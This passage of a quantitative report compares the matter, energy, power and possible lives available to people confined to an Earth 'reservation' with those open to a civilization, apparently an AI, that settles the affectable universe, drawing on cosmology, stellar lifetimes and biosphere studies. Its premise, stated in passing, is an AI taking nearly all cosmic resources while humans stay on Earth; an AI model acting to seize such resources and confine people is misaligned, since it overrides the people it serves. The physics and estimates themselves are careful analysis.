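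The newer split is still uncertain. Connor and colleagues used a single computer simulation of the universe to interpret the delays, and widened their error bars by 30% to allow for this. They also mention that another team, using eight bursts, found much less gas outside haloes.

Fukugita and Peebles estimate that planets make up about a millionth of the total density, or roughly 10^47 kg in the affectable universe. That is about 20 billion trillion times the mass of Earth, mostly in giant planets like Jupiter. Their estimate extrapolates from the few giant planets that astronomers had found around nearby stars by 2004, so it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

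### Testing the star count

Ord writes that the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. This can be tested against the inventory, though the test is this report's own calculation from published figures.

At half a solar mass each, 10^23 stars would weigh:

10^23 × 0.5 × 1.99 × 10^30 kg ≈ 10^53 kg

This is about 15 times the mass of the region's ordinary matter and more than twice the mass of its ordinary and dark matter combined, so the upper end of the range is impossible. Even if every atom were in a star, the region could hold only 6.8 × 10^21 stars of that size.

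The lower end comes much closer. Six per cent of the ordinary matter is 4.1 × 10^50 kg, or 2.0 × 10^20 solar masses. Fukugita and Peebles estimate that there are 2.1 stars for each solar mass of stellar material, which gives:

2.0 × 10^20 × 2.1 ≈ 4 × 10^20 stars

This is less than half of Ord's lower figure. Counting brown dwarfs and dead stars would raise it to roughly 7 × 10^20.

Most of the remaining doubt concerns small, faint stars, which contribute a lot of mass but hardly any light, so astronomers have to assume how many there are for each bright star. Under an older assumption with many small stars, stars could make up as much as 14% of ordinary matter, which would bring the count to about 10^21. *Problems of cosmology on small scales of the Universe* (2026) gives dark matter 42 times the mass of stars, which implies a similarly high share and about 9 × 10^20 stars.

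The radio bursts limit the number of stars without any assumption about faint ones, because matter in gas cannot also be in stars. Connor and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that stars contain at most 9% of ordinary matter, which corresponds to a limit of about 6 × 10^20 stars. Ord's lower figure of 10^21 is still acceptable as a round number, but 4 × 10^20 seems a better estimate. On that basis, the whole observable universe, with 22 times the volume, would contain only about 10^22 stars.

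The error has little effect on the rest of Ord's analysis, because Ord's inventory gives stars a similarly small share of the mass. But an estimate of how many planets, Dyson swarms or lives the region could support would be more than 200 times too high if it started from 10^23 stars.

### How much of the mass can become energy

The stars in the affectable universe emit about 4 × 10^46 W in total, according to Ord's figures. This agrees with Fukugita and Peebles's measurements of galaxy light, which imply 3 to 5 × 10^46 W, depending on the colour of light used for the calculation.

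Stars turn very little of their mass into light. In ten billion years at its present brightness, the Sun would give off about 0.07% of its mass as light. Fusion converts about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, and a star like the Sun fuses only the hydrogen in and around its core. Ord estimates that less than 0.1% of the mass of all stars will become starlight. That comes to less than 4 × 10^64 J, or about 29 billion years of the stars' present output.

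Ord's limit may be a little low, because gas mixes throughout the smallest stars, so they can eventually burn nearly all their hydrogen. But even if every star did this, the total would be only about 2 × 10^65 J. Fukugita and Peebles estimate that stars have already radiated as much energy as they would in 85 billion years at today's output, because galaxies used to form stars much faster. The energy already radiated is therefore about 10^65 J.

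A civilization could get more energy by fusing the hydrogen itself, including gas that would never have become part of a star. Hydrogen makes up about three-quarters of the mass of ordinary matter, so fusing all of it into helium would convert about 0.5% of that mass into energy.

Black holes could do much better. Gas falling towards a black hole usually forms a spinning disc around it. Friction heats the gas as it spirals inward, and the gas radiates energy until it reaches the innermost stable orbit, after which it falls in. For a black hole that does not rotate, general relativity gives the fraction of the mass released as:

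1 − √(8/9) ≈ 5.7%

Gas orbiting a rotating black hole in the direction of its spin can get closer and release more energy before it falls in. At the maximum possible spin, it releases 1 − √(1/3), or 42%, of its mass as energy. Astronomers often use about 30% as a practical limit, because the hole absorbs some of the light from the gas, which keeps its spin slightly below the maximum.

| Method | Share of mass released | Energy from the stars (4.1 × 10^50 kg) | Energy from all ordinary matter (6.8 × 10^51 kg) |
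|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | under 0.1% | under 4 × 10^64 J | not applicable |
| Fusing all the hydrogen | 0.5% | 2 × 10^65 J | 3 × 10^66 J |
| Accretion, black hole without spin | 5.7% | 2 × 10^66 J | 3 × 10^67 J |
| Accretion, greatest possible spin | 42% | 1.5 × 10^67 J | 2.6 × 10^68 J |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 3.7 × 10^67 J | 6.1 × 10^68 J |

Nobody knows how to convert matter completely into energy on a large scale, so the last row is only an upper limit. Accretion onto black holes already happens in nature, and black holes should be plentiful. Fukugita and Peebles's estimates imply about 7 × 10^17 black holes left by dead stars, or one for every 600 or so living stars, though they warn that the masses of these remnants are quite uncertain.

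The rate at which black holes can consume matter does not seem to be a serious obstacle either. If matter falls in too fast, the pressure of the escaping light pushes the rest away. At the highest rate this allows, an average non-spinning black hole could consume its share of the stars (about 300 solar masses) in roughly 100 million years. Taking stars apart, moving them and catching the radiation would be harder, and nobody has worked out how to do any of this across a galaxy.

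How a civilization gets its energy also affects how much it loses by arriving late. A civilization that depended on starlight would lose part of its supply during every billion years of travel. Ord points out that the starlight lost before arrival would be insignificant to a civilization that could use accretion.

### Why most of the matter may be out of reach

Dark matter outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one, and about half of it lies in haloes around galaxies and clusters. It would be harder to use than to reach because, as far as anyone knows, it interacts with ordinary matter only through gravity, so it would pass straight through any container or engine. Its particles don't rub against one another, so it would not form a glowing disc around a black hole, but it could fall in and make the hole heavier. In theory, the hole would slowly release that energy as *Hawking radiation*,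 but a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^67 years to do so.

Intergalactic gas is ordinary hydrogen and helium, but extremely thin. If 76% of ordinary matter were spread evenly through space, every five cubic metres would contain about the mass of one hydrogen atom. A kilogram of it would fill a cube almost 1.5 million km across, slightly wider than the Sun. A scoop with an opening of one square kilometre, moving at 1% of the speed of light, would need about 33 million years to collect that kilogram. Much of the gas lies in denser strands between galaxies, where collection would be easier, but the expansion of space is thinning any gas that gravity has not bound.

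The gas in haloes is a better prospect because it is denser, gravity will hold much of it in place as the universe expands, and it contains about three times as much matter as stars do.

| Matter a civilization can use | Mass | Change from stars alone, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and their remnants | 4.1 × 10^50 kg | 0 |
| All ordinary matter in galaxies and haloes | 1.6 × 10^51 kg | +0.6 |
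| All ordinary matter | 6.8 × 10^51 kg | +1.2 |
| All matter, including dark matter | 4.3 × 10^52 kg | +2.0 |

The energy available depends more on how a civilization extracts it than on how much gas it collects. Accretion onto non-spinning black holes yields at least 1.8 orders of magnitude more energy than starlight, and the greatest possible spin adds another 0.9. Collecting all the intergalactic gas as well would add 1.2.

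There is no obvious way to extract dark energy. An engine needs a difference to exploit, such as water at two heights or gas at two temperatures, and in the standard model dark energy has the same density everywhere. Ord notes that if it could be extracted, the supply would eventually dwarf everything else, since it grows without limit as space expands.

These totals assume the civilization can reach the whole affectable universe. If it expanded at half the speed of light, each total would be about one-eighth as large.

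## Earth's habitable future against the age of stars

People on a reservation on Earth could use the planet's sunlight only while it stayed habitable, probably another one to two billion years without intervention. The smallest stars burn for about ten trillion years, and new stars may keep forming for up to a hundred trillion. The age of stars should therefore last three to five orders of magnitude longer than Earth's biosphere. An AI that wanted to look after Earth could narrow this gap, but mostly by working in space, where people on the reservation could not go.

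### Why a brighter Sun kills plants

As the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, its core becomes denser, which speeds up fusion and makes the Sun brighter. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use this formula for the sunlight reaching Earth:

S / S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38t / 4.55)

S₀ is the sunlight today and S is the sunlight t billion years from now. Sunlight will be 9% stronger than today in one billion years and 20% stronger in two.

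Earth has a natural thermostat that offsets some of the warming from the brightening Sun. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) from volcanoes dissolves in rain, which slowly breaks down silicate rocks in a process called *weathering*. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where living things build them into shells that sink and become carbonate rock. Some of that rock moves down into the mantle, where heat frees the CO₂ for volcanoes to release again. Weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun should reduce the CO₂ in the air and weaken the greenhouse effect. The cycle responds in about half a million years, which is quick compared with the Sun's brightening.

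Plants need CO₂ to grow. If weathering speeds up a lot as the planet warms, Earth will stay cool but its plants will eventually starve. If weathering speeds up only a little, the plants will have enough CO₂ but will eventually die of heat. In both cases, the animals that depend on plants will die too.

### From 100 million years to nearly two billion

In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that the biosphere had only 100 million years left. They assumed that it would end when CO₂, now above 400 parts per million (ppm), fell to 150 ppm, below which most plants cannot grow. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out that *C4 plants*, such as maize and sugar cane, can manage on much less because they concentrate CO₂ inside their leaves. Using a limit of 10 ppm, they estimated that the biosphere had 900 million years left.

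Most estimates published over the next three decades fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the later studies used the 1992 climate model or a closely related one.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. They lowered the CO₂ limit for C4 plants to 2.9 ppm, which would by itself raise the 1992 estimate to 1.3 billion years. They also raised the temperature limit for plants from 323 K (50 °C) to 338 K (65 °C), and used newer data on weathering. Their formula for the rate of weathering, W, is:

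W / W₀ = exp((T − 288) / Tₑ) × (p / p₀)^β

T is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, p is the amount of CO₂ in the soil, and W₀ and p₀ are preindustrial reference values of W and p. The exponent β describes how strongly weathering depends on CO₂. Tₑ describes how strongly weathering depends on temperature, and a smaller Tₑ means a stronger response. Most earlier studies used a Tₑ of about 14 K, at which 10 K of warming would double the rate of weathering. Recent data suggest 30 to 40 K, at which the same warming would raise the rate by only 30% to 40%.

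Over long periods, weathering has to remove CO₂ as fast as volcanoes supply it. If warming speeds up weathering only slightly, a small fall in CO₂ restores the balance. Roots and decaying plant matter also add CO₂ to the soil, so when plants struggle, the soil loses some of this CO₂ and weathering slows. In the simulations by Graham and colleagues, the decline in atmospheric CO₂ can even reverse for a while, so the plants die of heat rather than CO₂ starvation.

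The limit of 338 K comes from a grass that grows near hot springs. It survived for weeks with its roots at that temperature for ten hours a day, but only with help from a virus-infected fungus. Other plants, including tomatoes and wheat, gained a similar tolerance from the infected fungus. Even so, 338 K seems a generous limit for a whole biosphere. With the older limit of 323 K, the estimate is 1.6 billion years. Across the weathering values that Graham and colleagues tested, it ranges from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

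Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added two complications. Seafloor rock also weathers, and if this weathering responds strongly to warming, it could shorten the plants' future by about 300 million years and make starvation the cause of death again. Volcanic activity also varies. When the variations were small, fewer than 1% of 10,000 simulations lost their land plants within 0.8 billion years, compared with 84% when the variations were ten times as large.

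The largest variations are hard to believe because they often shut volcanoes down almost completely. But plants also died early in a sizable share of the simulations that used a middle setting, which fits reconstructions of past volcanic activity well. Zhu and colleagues still think a future of more than a billion years is likely.

### A more detailed climate model

Most of these estimates came from climate models that treat Earth as a single point or divide it only into bands of latitude. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model, which calculates winds, clouds and ice across the globe. They ran 29 simulations, each with a fixed amount of sunlight and CO₂, until the climate settled, and used the results to trace two extreme futures. In one, strong weathering lowers CO₂ just fast enough to keep the average temperature at about 288 K. In the other, weathering is weak, CO₂ stays at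 400 ppm, and the planet warms.

| Years from now | CO₂ under strong weathering | Average temperature under weak weathering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 ppm | 288 K (15 °C) |
| 0.5 billion | 135 ppm | 296 K (23 °C) |
| 1 billion | 34 ppm | 301 K (28 °C) |
| 1.5 billion | 6 ppm | 309 K (36 °C) |
| 2 billion | 0.45 ppm | 348 K (75 °C) |

Under strong weathering, CO₂ would fall below 10 ppm in 1.35 billion years, below 2.9 ppm in 1.64 billion and below 1 ppm in 1.84 billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest that some plants could last until CO₂ fell to 1 ppm. Some desert plants can reuse the CO₂ from their own respiration, and some water plants can take carbon from dissolved bicarbonate. This limit is tentative because nobody has done the laboratory work needed to confirm it. Under weak weathering, temperatures would pass 323 K in 1.68 billion years and 338 K in 1.87 billion.

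The dates of 1.68 and 1.87 billion years are less precise than they look. They come from a straight line between two simulations, one at 1.5 billion years (309 K) and the next at 2 billion years (348 K). If the warming came suddenly, as it did in an earlier version of the model, heat could kill the plants at almost any time between the two. Haqq-Misra and Wolf also set the CO₂ levels themselves instead of simulating the carbon cycle, so the true path may lie between their two extremes.

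The oceans may not last that long either. In a *runaway greenhouse*, warming evaporates water, and the extra water vapour traps more heat until the oceans are gone. In a different three-dimensional model, this process starts in 1.1 billion years, while earlier work with the model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf use gives 2.19 billion. If the lower figure is right, the runaway greenhouse would start before the hardiest plants reached their limits.

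### People may have less time than plants

Plants and other photosynthetic life also supply the oxygen that people breathe. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran about 400,000 simulations from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 that ended with conditions like today's and ran those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 10% of its present level for 1.05 billion years and above 1% for 1.08 billion, give or take about 0.15 billion. People could not survive in air with only a tenth of today's oxygen, so in this model they would have to make their own by about that time.

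This result might be too pessimistic, because weathering in the model responds strongly to temperature and CO₂ falls steadily. A weaker response could delay the loss of oxygen. Longer survival of land plants might not delay it much by itself, since removing them from the model barely changed the date. Ozaki and Reinhard conclude that the loss of oxygen is inevitable as the Sun brightens, and that only the timing is uncertain.

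Heat could also become a problem for people long before it killed the plants. Under weak weathering, Earth would warm by 12 K in about 0.9 billion years, and warming beyond that threatens placental mammals. One billion years therefore seems a reasonable round figure for how long people could live on Earth without special measures.

But people would have plenty of time to prepare. They could grow crops in greenhouses with added CO₂ and cool their buildings. They could also spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. To keep sunlight at today's strength, the particles would have to block about 8% of it in one billion years and 17% in two. They fall out of the air within a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them for as long as they wanted to live on Earth.

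### How an AI could keep Earth habitable for longer

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) describes a more robust option, sunshades at the *inner Lagrange point*, about 1.5 million km from Earth, where an object can stay roughly between Earth and the Sun. One published scheme would use trillions of small shades to block 1.8% of the sunlight, which by the formula above would offset about 200 million years of brightening. In a simulation by Harry, the Sun exhausts the hydrogen in its core 4.7 billion years from now, when it is 1.55 times as bright as today. By then, shades would have to block 35% of the sunlight to keep it at its present strength.

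Another option is to move Earth further from the Sun. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001), in *Astronomical engineering*, worked out how to do this by sending a large asteroid or comet past Earth many times:

1. The object passes close in front of Earth as the planet moves along its orbit. Its gravity pulls Earth forward, which gives Earth energy and widens its orbit slightly.
2. The object then flies past Jupiter and regains the energy it lost.
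3. After a small course correction far from the Sun, it returns for another pass about 6,000 years later.

About a million passes would move Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so Earth would then receive as much sunlight as it does today when the Sun is about 2.2 times as bright. Korycansky and colleagues expect the Sun to reach that brightness in 6.3 billion years, and estimate that the move could extend the biosphere's life by up to five billion years. Earth would need to gain 8.7 × 10^32 J of orbital energy, as much as the Sun emits in 26 days.

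The flybys would be dangerous because the object, with a mass of about 10^19 kg and a diameter of roughly 200 km, would pass only a few thousand kilometres above the ground. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across. *The 'Earth Rocket'* (Wessels, 2017) proposes using Earth's own mass to drive the move instead, and calculates that there is enough for several billion years. This would avoid the flybys but use up part of the planet.

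The AI could also slow the Sun's brightening by star lifting, which means removing gas from the Sun. In Harry's simulation, removing 5 × 10^19 kg a year would keep Earth in the *habitable zone*, the range of distances from a star at which a planet can have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. This would eventually remove 13% of the Sun's mass.

Without star lifting, the Sun would swell into a red giant and reach its first peak about 7.7 billion years from now. In Harry's simulation, it becomes nearly 2,800 times as bright as today and almost as wide as Earth's present orbit. The Sun would also have lost mass, so Earth would drift outward and might escape being swallowed. The amount of lost mass is uncertain, according to *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin 1996), a survey of what physics predicts for the far future. If the Sun did swallow Earth, friction with its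 gas would drag the planet inward in about 50 years.

Harry thinks a sunshade 700,000 km wide, held just beyond the Moon's orbit, could protect Earth even from a red giant. If the shade failed, everything on the surface would die within hours. Once the Sun became a dim white dwarf, Earth would need the artificial sun described earlier. Harry estimates that fuel from the giant planets would run it for about 9 × 10^15 years, or for about 1.5 × 10^31 years if the AI added gas captured from interstellar space. An AI willing to use matter from beyond Earth could therefore keep the planet habitable long after today's stars had faded, though not indefinitely.

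These measures are meant to keep Earth's sunlight at its present strength while the Sun changes, so they would not give people more power than they have now. With a shade or a wider orbit, Earth's share of the Sun's output would fall. At 1.5 times the present distance, it would be less than half of today's share, a drop of about 0.35 orders of magnitude.

### How long the stars will shine

Adams and Laughlin call the period in which ordinary stars dominate the universe the *stelliferous era*. Its length depends mostly on small stars, which last much longer than large ones. A star's life as a hydrogen-burning star is approximately:

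t = 10^10 years × (M / M☉)^(−α)

M is the star's mass, M☉ is the Sun's mass, and α is between 3 and 4 for small stars.

| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Lifetime if α = 3 | Lifetime if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion years | 10 billion years |
| 0.5 | 80 billion years | 160 billion years |
| 0.25 | 640 billion years | 2.6 trillion years |
| 0.1 | 10 trillion years | 100 trillion years |

More detailed calculations favour the lower figure for the smallest stars, known as *red dwarfs*. A star with 8% of the Sun's mass, about the least that can sustain hydrogen fusion, takes around 11 trillion years to become 90% helium. It lasts so long because it starts with only a ten-thousandth of the Sun's brightness and can burn nearly all its hydrogen.

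About 80% of all the stars that have ever formed have hardly begun to age, and they will brighten as they get older. Adams and Laughlin estimate that in about a trillion years a galaxy like ours will still be as bright as roughly ten billion Suns, because its brightening red dwarfs will partly replace the light of the larger stars that have died.

New stars will prolong the era. At current rates, a typical spiral galaxy would turn all its gas into stars in 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as gas runs low. If its rate is proportional to the gas that remains, the time needed to go from M₀ to M₁ is:

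t = (5 to 15 billion years) × ln(M₀ / M₁)

The galaxy would take 120 to 350 billion years to go from ten billion solar masses of gas to one solar mass. Dying stars return some of their gas, which could make the supply last three or four times as long, and fresh gas falling into the galaxy could at most double that time. The gas would therefore last at most about three trillion years.

Adams and Laughlin allow a wider range, from 1 to 100 trillion years, partly because star formation may slow faster than the gas runs out. It could also stop early if the gas became too thin to collapse into stars. Ord gave the same range in 2021. The 1998 discovery that the expansion of space is accelerating probably changes little here, since gravity holds the gas inside galaxies.

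Stars formed late in the era might outlast today's red dwarfs. As galaxies accumulate heavy elements, objects too small to become stars today could burn hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin describe possible "frozen stars" with ice clouds in their atmospheres and a surface at about 273 K, the freezing point of water. They would be over a thousand times fainter than the faintest stars today and last correspondingly longer.

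### Three to five orders of magnitude

Dividing the length of the stelliferous era by Earth's habitable future gives the following gaps, in orders of magnitude.

| How long Earth stays habitable | Stars last 10^12 years | Stars last 10^13 years | Stars last 10^14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years (people without special measures) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 billion years (the hardiest plants) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
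| 6.3 billion years (Earth in a wider orbit) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 9.2 billion years (star lifting) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

For a reservation that relied on natural sunlight, the gap is three to five orders of magnitude, with a middle estimate of about four. The disagreement over plants changes it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, much less than the uncertainty about when the last stars will form. These figures compare only lengths of time. They cannot simply be multiplied by the ratio of power, because most starlight late in the era will come from faint stars.

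Settlers from the solar system would reach distant galaxies early enough to use most of this time. Ord calculates that craft travelling at a constant speed would arrive at half the galaxies they can reach within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. By then, most of today's stars with more than about half the Sun's mass would have burned out, but red dwarfs that live ten trillion years would be only about 1% of the way through their lives. Even if red dwarfs lasted only a trillion years, 90% of their lives would remain.

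Very little of this expansion would happen during the next billion years, while Earth is still naturally habitable. In that time, light can cover just under a billion of the 16.5 billion light-years it could eventually cross. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so settlers would have reached about 0.02% of the galaxies open to them. The same percentage applies to slower craft that keep a constant speed.

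Most of the settlers' time would come after travel between galaxy groups had ended. Ord estimates that the expansion of space will separate the Local Group from its neighbours in about 150 billion years, and that other groups will be cut off at around the same time. If the stars lasted ten trillion years, each group would be isolated for more than 98% of that time.

Some energy would remain after the last ordinary stars had faded. Brown dwarfs would occasionally collide and form new stars, over a timescale of about 10^22 years. White dwarfs might stay slightly warm by capturing dark matter, if its particles destroy one another when they meet. Protons may eventually decay and release energy too, though nobody has observed this. A civilization that had saved matter to feed to black holes could keep using energy long after the stars had gone, even without these sources.

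## Combining the shares into one figure

Over the rest of its habitable life, Earth will receive about one part in 3 × 10^30 of the energy that the stars of the affectable universe have yet to give off, a gap of 30.5 orders of magnitude. The gap is about 27 orders if we compare matter instead, and about 33 if the other civilization gets energy by feeding matter to black holes. The choice between these figures matters less than whether the other civilization ever leaves the solar system or the galaxy.

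### Power at a single moment

Power is the easiest quantity to compare, because the comparison requires no guess about the future. Ord's version of Kardashev's scale runs from ancient Mesopotamia, when people began to write, up to the affectable universe.

| Level | Size of the civilization | Power | How far Earth's sunlight falls short, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| K0 | Ancient Mesopotamia | about 10^8 W | not applicable |
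| K1 | A planet | 2 × 10^17 W | 0 |
| K2 | A star | 4 × 10^26 W | 9.3 |
| K3 | A galaxy | 4 × 10^37 W | 20.3 |
| K4 | The affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 W | 29.3 |

The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, but most are much fainter than the Milky Way, so the last step is a factor of only one billion.

Ord puts humanity at K0.55, just over halfway from K0 to K1 in orders of magnitude. The IEA's more recent figure for energy use would make that K0.57. People on a reservation could reach K1, about a quarter of the way from K0 to K4, but hardly any further, because waste heat would stop them from using much more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

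The figure of 29.3 orders of magnitude describes a moment that no civilization will experience, because most of today's larger stars would have burned out by the time settlers reached half the galaxies. A comparison that covers the whole future therefore has to use energy.

### Why multiplying power by time goes wrong

The last stars may form as late as 10^14 years from now, while Earth's plants have about 1.8 × 10^9 years left, a gap of 4.7 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the gap in power, which is 29.3 orders, would give 34.

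This calculation assumes that the stars will stay as bright as they are today for the whole 10^14 years. They would then give off:

4 × 10^46 W × 10^14 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 1.3 × 10^68 J

But converting every star in the region entirely into energy would release only 3.7 × 10^67 J, so the stars would have to radiate more than three times their own mass. Even if the era lasted only 10^13 years, they would have to radiate a third of their mass, and fusing all their hydrogen would release only about 0.5% of their total mass.

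Long-lived stars burn their fuel slowly, so the total energy a star releases does not grow in proportion to its lifetime. A red dwarf with 8% of the Sun's mass shines for about 11 trillion years, 1,100 times as long as the Sun. If it fuses all its hydrogen, it releases about 7 × 10^43 J over its whole life, about 60% of the 1.2 × 10^44 J that the Sun, at its present brightness, gives off in ten billion years.

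For Earth, multiplying power by time works well because the Sun's output changes slowly and Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun runs out of fuel.

### Total energy and total matter

Earth's total is its share of the Sun's power multiplied by the time the plants have left:

1.74 × 10^17 W × 1.8 × 10^9 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 1.0 × 10^34 J

The Sun's gradual brightening would add about 8%, which is too little to matter.

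The stars' total depends on their fuel, which Ord estimates will yield less than 4 × 10^64 J of starlight. Dividing a round figure of 3 × 10^64 J by Earth's total gives a ratio of 3 × 10^30, or 30.5 orders of magnitude.

If red dwarfs burn nearly all their hydrogen, the stars' total energy could be as high as 2 × 10^65 J, which would widen the gap to 31.3 orders of magnitude. But settlers would miss the light that stars gave off before they arrived. If that were half of the total, the gap would narrow by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

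| What is compared | Earth | Affectable universe | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 6.0 × 10^24 kg | 6.8 × 10^51 kg | 27.1 |
| Power today | 2 × 10^17 W | 4 × 10^46 W | 29.3 |
| Sunlight and starlight, in total | 1.0 × 10^34 J | 3 × 10^64 J | 30.5 |
| Sunlight and accretion, using matter in galaxies and haloes | 1.0 × 10^34 J | 8 × 10^66 J | 32.9 |
| Sunlight and accretion, using all ordinary matter and the fastest-spinning black holes | 1.0 × 10^34 J | 2.6 × 10^68 J | 34.4 |

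The last row is close to the mistaken figure of 34 orders, but only by coincidence.

The gap in matter is smaller than the gaps in energy because Earth has a lot of matter relative to the light it receives. Including dark matter would widen the matter gap to 27.9 orders of magnitude, and counting only stars would narrow it to 25.8.

The fourth row assumes that the other civilization drops its matter into non-spinning black holes, which releases 5.7% of the mass as energy, while people on Earth use only sunlight. If people could do the same with Earth, they would get 3 × 10^40 J, about three million times the sunlight they have left. The energy gap would then equal the matter gap, which is 26.4 orders of magnitude for the matter in galaxies and haloes. The other 6.5 orders of magnitude in the row come from the energy in Earth's mass, which people could not release without destroying the planet.

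Comparing sunlight with starlight is the fairest way to compare energy, because both sides use the same source in the same way. But an AI that could settle other galaxies would probably use a source that offered over 200 times as much energy as starlight, so 33 orders of magnitude seems the better estimate of the gap in the energy each side would end up using. The gap in matter is more relevant to a civilization that wants building material, though people on a reservation could dig up only a thin outer layer of Earth's 6 × 10^24 kg.

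The gap could be much wider in computation. Under *Landauer's principle*, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature. Space is now at 2.7 K and cools as it expands. Ord calculates that it will be a trillion times colder in about 500 billion years and will level off at about 10^-30 K. A civilization that stored its matter until then could in principle do about 10^30 times as much computing with each joule. People on Earth could not wait, because sunlight has to be used as it arrives and the ground is about 100 times warmer than space is today.

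In theory, the gap in computation would then exceed 60 orders of magnitude. Ord treats this only as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build computers that work reliably at such temperatures. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have also questioned whether waiting would help.

### Counts of future lives

Philosophers who write about the long-term future usually count lives instead of joules. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a century each. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* assumes ten billion people instead, which gives 10^17.

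In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give a much lower figure, 10^14, because they calculate an expected number of lives. They assume ten billion lives per century for a billion years, which again makes 10^17, and multiply that by a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long. The three estimates therefore differ very little on how many people Earth could support.

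For lives beyond Earth, Bostrom's best-known estimate comes from *Superintelligence*. The passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. The EA Forum wiki gives Bostrom's number of reachable stars as 10^18 to 10^20. The upper figure leads to the usual total:

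10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^16 lives per planet = 10^35 lives

This is 19 orders of magnitude more than Earth's 10^16, far less than the gap in power. The calculation gives every settled planet the same population and lifetime as Earth, so the 19 orders come only from the number of settled planets. It leaves out nearly all the starlight, because an Earth-like planet catches about one part in two billion of its star's light (9.3 orders) and nine stars in ten have no settlers (1 order). Adding these to 19 gives the 29.3 orders of the gap in power. The match is this close because the stars of the affectable universe are together about as bright as 10^20 Suns, or ten Suns for each settled planet.

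Bostrom knew that the estimate was low. Dismantling uninhabitable planets to build new ones could add at least two more orders of magnitude, and people could use far more of the starlight by living in *O'Neill cylinders*, large rotating habitats in space.

The 2013 paper gives a lower bound of 10^34 biological *life-years* in the accessible universe, which is 10^32 lives of a century each. Comparing 10^34 directly with the 10^16 lives on Earth would exaggerate the gap by a factor of 100.

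Counting digital minds makes the gap much wider. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that computers could support at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length, and *Superintelligence* raised this to 10^58, which is 42 orders of magnitude above 10^16. But this compares digital minds elsewhere with biological people on Earth. By Bostrom's figures, about 23 of the 42 orders come from switching to digital minds. People on a reservation might make the same switch, as far as their sunlight allowed.

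### Checking the most detailed table

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, published the most detailed set of estimates. It covers four scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth, fills the solar system, fills the Milky Way, or spreads across the affectable universe. In each case Newberry multiplies the number of lives per century by the number of centuries:

1. On Earth, there are 11 billion lives per century for a million years, a rough estimate of how long humanity would last if it faced only natural risks.
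2. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the solar system could support 2 × 10^19 lives per century. Settlement lasts an average of 2.5 billion years.
3. For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies the solar system's figure by the number of stars, about 10^11. The average duration is 2.5 trillion years, after allowing for the risk that the vacuum of space itself collapses.
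4. The affectable universe has the same duration and an average of four billion settled galaxies, each supporting as many lives as the Milky Way.

In the third step, multiplying 2 × 10^19 by 10^11 should give 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but Newberry gives 10^25. The estimate for the affectable universe uses this figure, so it is also too low.

| Where people live | Lives, as printed | Lives, by the method described | Gap from Earth, by the method described |
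|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^14 | 0 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 12.7 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 | 26.7 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 2 × 10^50 | 36.3 |

Newberry's separate estimates for digital minds support this reading. Switching to digital minds multiplies the population by 10^4 on Earth and in the solar system, but by 10^9 in the Milky Way. Nothing about a galaxy would make digital minds more efficient. Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, but *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reprints the Milky Way figure in a table.

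The corrected gap of 36.3 orders is wider than any of the energy gaps above. Almost six orders come from three of Newberry's assumptions:

- **Earth's future is shorter.** A million years is 3.3 orders less than the 1.8 billion years for which plants could survive.
- **The stars never dim.** Newberry's populations depend on today's starlight lasting for 2.5 trillion years, which would take about 100 times as much energy as the stars will give off. This is the same error as multiplying power by time, and it adds 2.0 orders.
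- **Every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way.** Newberry's four billion galaxies would be about four times as bright as the affectable universe really is, which adds 0.6 orders.

Without these, the gap would be 30.4 orders of magnitude, almost exactly the gap between sunlight and starlight. Starlight alone could not support the populations, but a civilization that fed matter to black holes could have enough energy for them.

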